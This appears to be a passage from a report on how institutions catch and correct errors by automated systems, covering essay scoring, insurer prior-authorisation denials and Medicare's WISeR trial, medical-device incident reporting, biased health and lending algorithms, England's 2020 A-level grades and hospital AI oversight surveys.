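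The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and found a temporary technical fault. It rescored the affected essays and checked the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches. The state had resolved the problem by early August. The fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, spread across 145 districts, an average of about ten per district. A district that saw only its own results could easily have taken the errors for isolated mistakes.

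Massachusetts also had people mark 10% of the essays as a check on the AI. If staff chose that sample at random, it would have contained about 140 of the faulty marks among 75,000 essays. If the AI and the human markers normally gave different marks to 20% of essays, the fault would have raised that figure by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. A list of essays on which the two marks differed by five points or more would have been much more useful, because a zero that should have been a six would stand out.

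A random audit of 1,000 essays would have contained only about two of the faulty ones. Audits measure common errors well, but somebody who knows the student and looks at the mark is more likely to notice a rare and severe fault. The checking period gave teachers a chance to do that before the marks became final.

### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Health insurers in the United States often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, a step called prior authorisation. Many people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, choose a private version called Medicare Advantage. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million requests and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors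 appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

About 380,000 of the 4.1 million denials were therefore reversed, and about 3.6 million went unchallenged. The 80.7% reversal rate can't be applied to the unchallenged denials, for the same reason that the 28% in Texas can't be applied to every test. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some denials are plainly correct. But some patients with a strong case may have given up, paid for the treatment themselves or gone without it.

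KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collects 2025 figures that the largest insurers published under a new federal rule.

| Type of insurance | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid plans run by private insurers (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace | 18% | 43% |

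The 2024 figure of 80.7% covers all Medicare Advantage insurers and the 2025 figure of 67% covers only the six largest, so the fall doesn't show that first decisions improved. The differences between types of insurance are also hard to interpret. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to review first appeals more carefully. A high reversal rate may therefore partly reflect a better appeals process.

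### The role of AI in a denial

None of these figures isolates denials made by AI. Insurers report how many requests they refused, but not whether software made the decision, recommended it or had no part in it. An insurer might use AI only to approve simple requests immediately, in which case people would have made all its denials. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor left a document out of the first request, rather than because the first decision showed poor judgement.

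Appeal records are also hard to interpret in lawsuits over algorithmic denials. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over a model called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used it to cut off payment for care that doctors considered necessary, and that it had an error rate of 90%. They based this rate on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the breach of contract claims proceed.

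If both of the families' figures are right, known reversals amount to about 0.18% of denials. A 90% reversal rate would be a strong reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show how many of the 99.8% of denials that weren't appealed were wrong. A lawsuit can help if the court orders the insurer to disclose how often staff deviated from the model's estimate, which the public statistics omit.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

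In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, doctors have rarely needed advance approval. That changed in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies use AI to review requests for treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A clinician must review each request before the company refuses it, although the experiments on human review suggest this won't catch every error.

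The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets out what a doctor can do after a refusal. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. The company should normally answer each request within three days. A formal appeal is possible only after Medicare has denied a claim for payment, so the doctor has to treat the patient first and risk not being paid.

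CMS pays the companies for each refusal that stands. The payment is 25% of what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area, with some adjustments, so a company gets about $500 if the typical spending is $2,000. It gets nothing if a resubmission succeeds within 120 days or Medicare pays the claim after an appeal. If a company wrongly refuses 100 such requests and doctors get 40 of the refusals reversed, it still earns about $30,000 from the other 60. Cohen (2026) reports in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that CMS also adjusts payments for quality, including the accuracy of decisions, but a low score cuts them by only 5% to 10%. The largest cut would reduce the company's $30,000 by $3,000.

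The records behind Cohen's article came from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that is critical of the trial. According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. Any approvals it gave on that basis can't be used to judge the quality of its AI.

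Early figures from Texas come closer to separating the first decision from the final one. About 62% of requests there were approved at first, and physicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites the Washington Post. Physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first, or about 58%. If software alone made the first decision, it was set to refer many acceptable requests to a person, which is safer than refusing them outright but causes delay. The figures can't show how many of the remaining 16% deserved approval.

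CMS responded to complaints by sending warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026). The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and the Arizona company had sent no decision letters. These letters give the reasons for a refusal and explain how to appeal it. CMS also questioned Virtix about its pattern of denials and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. Two of the companies replied, mostly blaming the rushed start. The warning letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care.

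Patients waited longer, at least in Washington, where hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. The reports come from a survey of 16 hospitals that Senator Cantwell's office published in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* to argue against the trial.

The best-measured result so far is how much care patients received. Researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that steroid injections for back pain were 15% below the expected level in the first half of 2026, and other targeted treatments were nearly 20% below it. The gap was widest in the first three months. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization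 of low value care* (2026) reports that other treatments didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that the trial caused the drop. The data also include patients outside Medicare, so the effect on those in the trial may have been larger.

The researchers can't yet say whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and appeals won't answer the question. If a doctor stops recommending an injection because the paperwork takes too long, there is no refusal to contest. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar patients in both groups of states and compare their pain, their use of other treatments and their later operations. In a June letter, Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for simpler figures, including the rates of refusal and appeal in each state. Congress may end the trial before much of this evidence arrives, because the law that currently funds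 it expires on 11 December 2026.

### Cost, delay and retraining

The arrangements differ most in who has to act first and in what the institution does beyond the contested case.

| Arrangement | Who has to act | Cost and delay for them | Effect beyond the single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring on request in Texas | District or parent | $50 if the score doesn't change, and a wait of weeks | School ratings may change, but Arlington had to appeal again |
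| Automatic rescoring in Texas | No one | None | Districts see the old and new marks |
| Checking period in Massachusetts | Teacher or district | Staff time, and about three weeks in 2025 | Contractor found and rescored about 1,400 essays |
| Appeal in Medicare Advantage | Patient or doctor | Paperwork, and possibly delayed care | Insurers publish reversal rates |
| Resubmission or appeal in WISeR | Doctor | Paperwork, delay or the risk of unpaid treatment | Company loses its payment if the refusal falls |

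Automatic review works best when a simple rule can identify the cases where an error would matter most, such as a score just below a boundary. New Jersey similarly sends unusual and borderline answers to people before it issues any marks. WISeR instead exempts doctors from review if the companies have approved at least 90% of their requests. This saves those doctors a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't correct a model that keeps wrongly refusing other doctors' requests.

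Massachusetts is the only one of these cases in which a complaint clearly led to a search for the same fault elsewhere. The Texas agency checks its engine against other human marks, but its description of the scoring process ends with the district receiving the rescored mark and doesn't mention using that mark to improve the engine.

Retraining a model directly on appeal results could make it worse. If Texas retrained an unbiased scoring engine on all the essays that had gained marks after an appeal, the engine would learn to mark too generously, because the rules don't allow a mark to fall and every correction would be upwards. If an insurer treated every uncontested denial as correct, its model would learn to repeat any wrongful denials that patients had not challenged.

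An institution can avoid both problems by using appeals to identify possible faults, then checking a random sample before changing the system. If third-grade essays keep gaining marks on appeal, the state could have people mark 500 third-grade essays chosen at random, most of which nobody had contested. The new marks could be higher or lower than the engine's, so the state could use them to measure the fault and retrain the engine.

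## Incident reports and investigations of failures

When an AI tool recommends a dangerous dose and a pharmacist notices in time, the patient has nothing to appeal against and may never hear about it. But the pharmacist can file an incident report, which describes something that went wrong or nearly did. For an incident to lead to a change, somebody has to recognise that AI played a part, report it, connect it with similar incidents, find the cause, assign a named person to fix it and check that the fix works. Most reports on AI contain too little information for the later steps. A few thorough investigations are much more informative, but they deal with unusual cases.

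### Recognising and reporting an AI error

ECRI, the nonprofit with an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use, asked 124 people about AI errors in the past year. Most were managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one percent had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and selective to show how often AI errs.

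One reason may be that AI output often looks like everything else in a patient's record. Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes, which draft the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation. If the note contains the wrong dose, a nurse who reads it a week later can't easily tell whether the doctor misspoke, the scribe transcribed it wrongly or somebody edited the draft badly.

Staff also don't report many of the problems they recognise. An article in TechNation on ECRI's list of hazards for 2023 quotes a clinician who saw a device problem "all the time" but had found a workaround. A workaround protects only the patients of staff who know about it, so it doesn't help other hospitals, and it removes the annoyance that might have led someone to report the fault.

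### ECRI's reporting network

In August 2026 ECRI began accepting reports of errors involving AI through its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports on medical technology since 1972. The service is free and confidential. It accepts reports on AI tools as well as regulated devices, so it can cover AI scribes and other software that device registers leave out. ECRI also asks for reports of near misses, such as a wrong output that someone caught before it reached a patient.

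ECRI's clinicians and engineers sort and investigate each report, then tell the sender what they found. If they believe a device is hazardous, they notify the manufacturer and "encourage them to correct it", according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. They may also publish an alert with advice for other hospitals. By November the network had begun receiving reports about AI, according to Health Data Management.

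A shared network is useful mainly because it can group cases. Suppose a software update makes a scribe drop allergies from one note in 5,000. A hospital that writes 10,000 notes a month will have about two such errors a month, and if anyone notices them, the hospital may blame the doctors. If 20 hospitals report one case each, ECRI can see that they all use the same product and that the errors began in the same week. Individual school districts had much the same trouble detecting the Massachusetts essay fault, because the errors were scattered among them.

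ECRI can't order a manufacturer to change anything, and its rules don't require hospitals to act on its alerts. The number of reports won't show how often a product fails, because ECRI doesn't know how often hospitals use the product. It is too early to tell how many reports about AI will lead to a correction.

### AI reports in the FDA's database

The FDA has a much older collection of reports, the MAUDE database. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched the database for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood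 glucose monitor for consumers, account for 594 of them.

Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices have no adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 devices, 5.2% of those it studied. The other devices may be safe or rarely used, or their users may not recognise or report errors. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two products with the most reports may simply have unusually diligent manufacturers.

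The reports that do exist often lack basic facts, and more often for AI than for devices in general.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Missing dates and places in incident reports are a particular problem for AI. Investigators need the date to match the event to a software version, and the place to check whether the device fails mainly at hospitals whose patients differ from those in its training data.

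The categories can also be misleading. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report indicated that the monitor had caused the death. Another report, classed as an injury, described a heart analysis that wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software. Two reports about a patient-monitoring platform described emergency alerts that never reached the right staff. These were classed only as malfunctions because no patient was seriously harmed, although the same failure could kill someone.

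A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery. In roughly the system's first three years, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The increase from fewer than three reports a year to more than 20 is a good reason to investigate, but surgeons may also have used the system more often, and publicity or lawsuits may have prompted some reports. According to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026), there were at least 1,401 reports on AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, and the FDA warns that such reports often lack detail and aren't enough on their own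 to establish blame.

Some manufacturers combine many events in one summary report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that the FDA said in 2019 it was ending a programme of this kind, but continued to allow summaries through unpublished exemptions. The study Kenner describes, which covers all devices and not AI in particular, found that 57% of the summary reports identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from anyone counting reports.

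Grouping AI cases across countries is harder still. Ong, Kale and colleagues reviewed 20 regulators' databases in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) and found that most don't mark which devices use AI. The standard vocabularies for naming devices have no AI terms, and one product may have different names in different countries. Ong's team tried to sort the reports with language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough, so people had to read them.

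Better forms would solve only part of the problem. A model that gives a patient an 80% risk of a disease hasn't necessarily made an error if the patient doesn't have it. If only 30 of 100 patients given that risk have the disease, the model is badly miscalibrated, but no single case proves it. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers also check performance across groups of patients and report every quarter on important changes in their training data or in how hospitals use the device. This would make incident reporting more like monitoring, and it would require outcome data that many manufacturers don't have.

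### A proposed hospital review of AI failures

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review deaths and complications to learn what to change. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a similar meeting for errors and near misses involving clinical AI. In one of its illustrative cases, a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis visits a new primary care doctor and asks for a methotrexate refill. Her old records list a 10 mg dose but not how often she takes it, and her pill bottle is labeled for daily use.

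People with arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. The AI tool nevertheless recommends a refill for daily use, with a follow-up and blood tests in six weeks. By then, the patient would have taken 42 doses instead of six.

The review begins when someone, in this case the doctor, notices the error. The doctor fills in a short form with the information given to the tool, its answer, the answer it should have given and the harm that could have followed. Staff then preserve the evidence, including the exact prompt, the software version and any logs, since an update might make the error impossible to reproduce. If the logs are missing, the review can still go ahead, but staff record their absence as a weakness that may need fixing.

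Next, a panel with clinical, technical and safety expertise reconstructs the event, with a pharmacist if necessary. It classifies the case in four parts:

| Part | Finding in the methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete records and a pill bottle with the wrong instructions |
| Mechanism | The tool relied on the bottle and missed a well-known dosing hazard |
| Clinical pathway | The doctor received a dangerous recommendation and might have accepted it |
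| Corrective action | An automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug, verification of outside records, pharmacist review of risky refills and monitoring of similar cases |

The classification keeps the panel from blaming only the doctor or only the software. The automatic check applies a fixed rule whatever the AI recommends, so the hospital may be able to add it without waiting for the vendor to retrain the model. But the incomplete records and the wrong label could also mislead a doctor who doesn't use AI, so the hospital needs the other measures too.

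Finally, the panel gives each action an owner and a deadline and plans a follow-up. For example, it could enter 50 fictitious daily prescriptions for arthritis patients in a test system. If the new check stopped all 50, it could still miss up to about 6% of such prescriptions. The panel should also enter correct weekly prescriptions, because staff will soon ignore a check that interrupts them for no reason.

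No hospital has yet shown that these reviews prevent errors. Mui and colleagues based their five cases on written scenarios given to language models, not on real incidents. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had co-written the proposal, and the cases were fairly clear medication errors. Reviewers from different hospitals might agree less about a missed diagnosis in which the AI's role was uncertain. The panel also needs to be independent of the vendor and able to assign work to other departments, because without that power even good case reports may not lead to changes.

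### Blame-free reporting and enforcement

The proposed reviews are blame-free, meant to prevent a recurrence and not to punish anyone. US aviation has a similar arrangement. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA instead of the regulator, and they usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The law also limits how records from some US hospital reviews can be used in lawsuits.

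A nurse who doesn't expect punishment is more likely to admit that she clicked through an alert without reading it. The hospital can then learn, for example, that her screen shows 40 alerts an hour, which it wouldn't learn by disciplining her. If reporting becomes safer for staff, the number of reports may rise even though care hasn't become more dangerous. Hospitals that reward departments for having few reports therefore tend to discourage staff from reporting problems.

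Blame-free reporting is less likely to reveal a harmful policy that managers chose deliberately, because employees may see the policy as normal business rather than an incident. This kind of reporting can also let an institution receive reports of the same fault for years without consequences, while confidentiality keeps patients and other hospitals from finding out.

Enforcement officials can demand internal documents and seek a court order if an institution refuses to change. But the threat of punishment discourages institutions from looking for faults. A lender that tests its model for discrimination may create evidence that could later be used against it. US credit rules keep some self-tests confidential if the lender corrects what it finds, but the protection doesn't cover analyses of existing loan files, an obvious way to test a credit model.

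The two approaches can work together if the law protects honest reports but punishes concealment and failure to fix known dangers. Mui and colleagues similarly want reviews to be blame-free but not "accountability-free". Keeping the two approaches separate may be hard in practice, because staff who distrust their employer will not care much which office receives the report.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

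In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* in *Science*. The paper audited an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The researchers had the records and risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

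At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. In a simulation of a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year, which its designers used as a stand-in for need. It didn't use race as an input. But Black patients' costs were about $1,800 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The model learned this pattern and treated lower spending as better health.

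Ordinary accuracy checks would have missed the fault, because Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs. The researchers found it only because they also compared the scores with patients' health. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) points out that a biased proxy can build inequity into a model that does well on conventional measures. Doctors who reviewed the referrals offset only a small part of the bias.

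The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

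In a separate test at the hospital, the researchers trained two models on the same data, one to predict costs and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Predicting conditions instead of costs nearly doubled Black patients' share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

Press reports identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth. Optum replied that its algorithm predicted cost very well, as intended, and that doctors should use it alongside other information. Within days, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm unless the company could show that it wasn't discriminatory.

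Selecting expensive patients might be reasonable for a programme meant to save money, so Optum had a point, but hospitals were using the score to decide who needed help. Changing the label was what Argyris called double-loop learning, because it changed the model's purpose. The test showed that the new label reduced bias in the scores, but it didn't track which patients got into the programmes or whether their health improved.

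### England's A-level grades in 2020

When Covid-19 closed schools in March 2020, the UK government cancelled A-level exams. It told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to produce grades with a national distribution similar to that of earlier years. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous, so it used a statistical formula to decide how many students at each school would get each grade.

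In a simplified form, the expected share of students with a given grade was:

Expected share = c + r × (p − q)

Here c is the share of the school's students who got that grade in that subject in 2017–2019. Ofqual used national data to predict grades from earlier exam results, both for this year's students (p) and for the school's previous students (q). The variable r is the share of students whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

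Suppose 20% of a school's past maths students got at least an A, and their earlier results had predicted 25%. This year's students have earlier results that predict 35%, and Ofqual has data for everyone. The expected share is 20 + (35 − 25), or 30%. In a class of 20, the top six students in the ranking get at least an A. If the teachers had proposed at least an A for ten students, those ranked seventh to tenth drop to a B, however good their work was. Ofqual also made a national adjustment, which could move some students across a grade boundary.

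Ofqual treated small classes differently because they had too few past results. A subject with four students a year has only 12 results from three years, so one unusually good student changes the historical share by more than eight percentage points. Ofqual measured class size by averaging present and past entries. For classes of about five students or fewer, it used the teachers' grades. For classes between that size and about 15, it combined the teachers' grades with the statistical results. In larger classes, the teachers' grades had no effect, but their ranking of students still did.

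The exception was statistically sensible, but it favoured students in small classes because teachers' grades were usually higher. Private schools have more small classes than state schools. At private schools, the share of grades that were A or A*, the two highest, rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form colleges, which tend to have large classes.

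Ofqual had tested the method on results from 2019. Teachers hadn't ranked that year's students, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam results. The test therefore couldn't show how much harm a teacher's mistaken ranking would do.

Others had anticipated problems. The Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experts in April 2020 but objected to the confidentiality terms. In July, Parliament's education committee urged Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that others could examine it. Ofqual released the full details only on 13 August, the day students got their results.

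The formula set about 39% of the grades, or about 280,000, below the teachers' assessments. Students who lost university places protested, and individual appeals were not an adequate remedy for so many lowered grades. On 17 August the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades and gave each student the teacher's grade, unless the calculated one was higher. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, compared with about 25% in 2019. The reversal also left universities with more qualified applicants than they had planned for.

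The formula had done what the government asked, since the national share of top grades stayed below 28% in the original results, but it failed individual students. Refining it could not have shown how a particular student would have done in an exam that never took place, and students at schools with poor past results had little chance to prove they were exceptions.

Ofqual's chair told MPs in September 2020 that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the approach. In March 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, concluded in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* that public confidence depended on more than technical design. Its lessons included being open about a model's limits from the start, seeking outside scrutiny early, and considering the effects on individuals as well as on overall results. It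 also advised public bodies to ask whether a statistical model is the right answer to the problem.

### Earnest's student-loan models

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances student loans. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's automated underwriting had put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair treatment. The company denied the allegations and settled without admitting wrongdoing. No court decided whether Earnest's models were unlawful.

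One allegation concerned Earnest's use of the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on federal loans within a few years, to score people who wanted to refinance their loans. If two nurses had the same income and had never missed a payment, but one attended a college with a default rate of 12% and the other a college with a rate of 2%, the first would get a lower score because of other people's defaults. According to the attorney general, using the rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms.

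A college's default rate may well help predict repayment. But much of the case relies on the doctrine of disparate impact, under which Earnest could still be liable if a less harmful method would have worked as well. States can enforce their own disparate impact laws even if federal rules drop the doctrine.

The attorney general also alleged that, until 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who didn't have at least a green card (US permanent residency). This was a fixed rule, not a pattern a model had learned. According to the attorney general, Earnest also had not tested its models for unequal effects, had trained them on underwriters' discretionary decisions, had let staff bypass them without proper oversight, and had given some refused applicants inaccurate reasons.

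Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the cohort default rate and the automatic immigration rule. It must also keep an inventory of its models, test them for unfair outcomes, have written policies and a team to oversee them, and report regularly to the attorney general. These duties resemble those in bank guidance on model risk, but Earnest can face legal action if it doesn't comply. The terms the attorney general announced cover future lending and don't require Earnest to reopen old refusals.

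### Who found the faults and who could correct them

| | Health algorithm | A-level grades | Earnest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the fault | Researchers with access to hospital records | Students and schools, after early warnings from MPs and statisticians | State attorney general |
| How long it took | At least four years from the first scores studied to publication | Hours after the results came out, and four days until withdrawal | At least two years from the end of the immigration rule to the settlement |
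| Who could act | The manufacturer could change the label, and hospitals could stop using the score | Ofqual and the government | Earnest, under pressure from the attorney general |
| What changed | The model, in a test on past data | Every lowered grade and the rule for awarding them | The lender's rules, its model inputs and its oversight |

The A-level fault was discovered fastest because all students received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Patients whom the health algorithm passed over received no notice and had no reason to suspect a fault. Refused borrowers did receive a notice, but it couldn't show them that other applicants from the same college had also scored badly.

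The speed of correction also depended on who had the authority to act. Ofqual and the government could replace all the grades at once and were under strong political pressure to do so. The researchers who audited the health algorithm had no power over it and depended on the manufacturer's cooperation. In Massachusetts, the attorney general could threaten legal action but had to build a case first.

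### Famous failures and missing near misses

These investigations are well known because the faults affected many people and involved race or young people's futures. A professor or an attorney general is unlikely to investigate a scoring error that charges 30 borrowers slightly too much interest. Well-known cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI systems fail, and they probably make finding and fixing the cause look more common than it is.

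Incident databases have a different bias, because staff probably report very few near misses. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm and only 4% near misses. In most kinds of safety work, near misses far outnumber injuries. Hospitals lose useful evidence when near misses go unreported, since a caught error can reveal the same fault as a harmful one and also shows which safeguard worked.

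A review of ordinary cases can fill some of these gaps. The African primary care study in which harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical notes was one such review. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, its reviewers examined 1,469 visits to 16 Kenyan clinics and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). In 118 visits (8.0%), they found that an existing risk to the patient had been fully removed. An incident database would have contained some of the harmful cases and almost none of those in which a risk was removed. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days and no serious adverse events that the researchers attributed to the model.

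A hospital can check whether a fix worked by reviewing random samples of the tool's recommendations from before and after it. If it reviews 1,000 from each period and finds 30 errors before the fix and ten after, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, and the result doesn't depend on whether staff file reports. Incident counts are harder to interpret. If reports of wrong doses fall from six in the three months before a fix to two in the three months after, the fix may have worked, but staff may also have used the tool less or grown tired of reporting.

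## Surveys of what institutions do in practice

Surveys cover many more hospitals, banks and schools than the well-known investigations, which provide little information about the thousands of institutions that were not investigated. But surveys usually rely on one employee's account of their own institution's oversight. The most detailed recent figures come from US hospitals.

### Testing and monitoring in US hospitals

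The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals every year about their information technology. It asks each chief executive to pass the survey to whoever knows most about the subject, typically the chief information officer. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,253 hospitals, or 51%, responded in 2024. Of these, 71% used predictive AI, meaning software in the patient-record system that classifies patients or gives them a risk score.

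Those hospitals reported what share of their models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", with separate answers for accuracy, bias, and "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring".

| Type of check | All or most models | At least a few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 79% | 18% |

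Only about 3% to 5% of hospitals said they had evaluated none of their models. More worryingly, about a fifth of respondents couldn't say whether anyone had tested the models for bias, though they were supposed to know the hospital's software best. A clinical department may have run tests without telling them, but then they might not hear about evidence of a fault either.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* states that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals monitored models after launch, while Chang and colleagues put the share at 79%. The figures differ because the researchers counted the answers differently. The lower figure matches the share of hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, and the higher one includes those that monitored only a few.

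The wording of the question also makes it easy to say yes. A hospital that checked its model once, a month after launch, can give the same answer as one that keeps a weekly control chart. A hospital can also say yes based on a test that used data from its whole health system, even though a model may perform much better at some hospitals than at others, as the first Epic sepsis model did. The answers don't show whether the test was any good, whether it found a fault or whether anyone then changed the model.

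Hospitals that didn't respond may also differ from those that did. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers for size, ownership and region, but the weighting can't correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because they had little oversight to report. If 58% of the responding hospitals monitor most of their models but only 40% of the others do, the national figure would be about 49%.

Researchers could check the survey answers by asking for documents. Suppose they asked 100 randomly chosen hospitals that reported monitoring most of their models for their latest monitoring report. If 60 could produce one, the share of hospitals with documented monitoring would be about 35%, compared with the 58% that reported monitoring. The researchers could also ask for an example of a change that resulted from a report, which would be better evidence that the hospital corrects its errors.

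### The spread of generative AI in 2025

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the 2025 survey, which had a response rate of 55%. By then 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI. The most common use, reported by 73% of hospitals, was drafting notes from recordings of consultations. The study covered adoption but not testing, and the 2024 questions on testing covered only predictive models, so neither shows how many hospitals check these drafts for errors.

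The reported share of hospitals with predictive AI in their patient-record system fell from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, but it is unlikely that so many hospitals stopped using it. The 2024 analysis left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 analysis counted them as not using AI. The wording of the question also changed.

In a separate survey of 233 health systems, nearly 70% of finance chiefs reported some governance structure for AI in 2025, up from 40% in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*. "Some governance structure" could mean a committee that reviews every model each quarter or one that rarely meets.

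### Independent hospitals and hospital systems

Small hospitals test their models somewhat less than large ones, but the gap between independent hospitals and members of multi-hospital systems is much wider.

| Hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitored all or most after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
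| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Epic patient records | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other suppliers' records | 52% | 45% | 49% |

A likely reason is that a hospital system can employ one team of analysts for all its members, so even a 50-bed hospital can get its models tested. But part of the gap may not be real, because a head office can give the same answer for 30 hospitals without knowing what happens in each.

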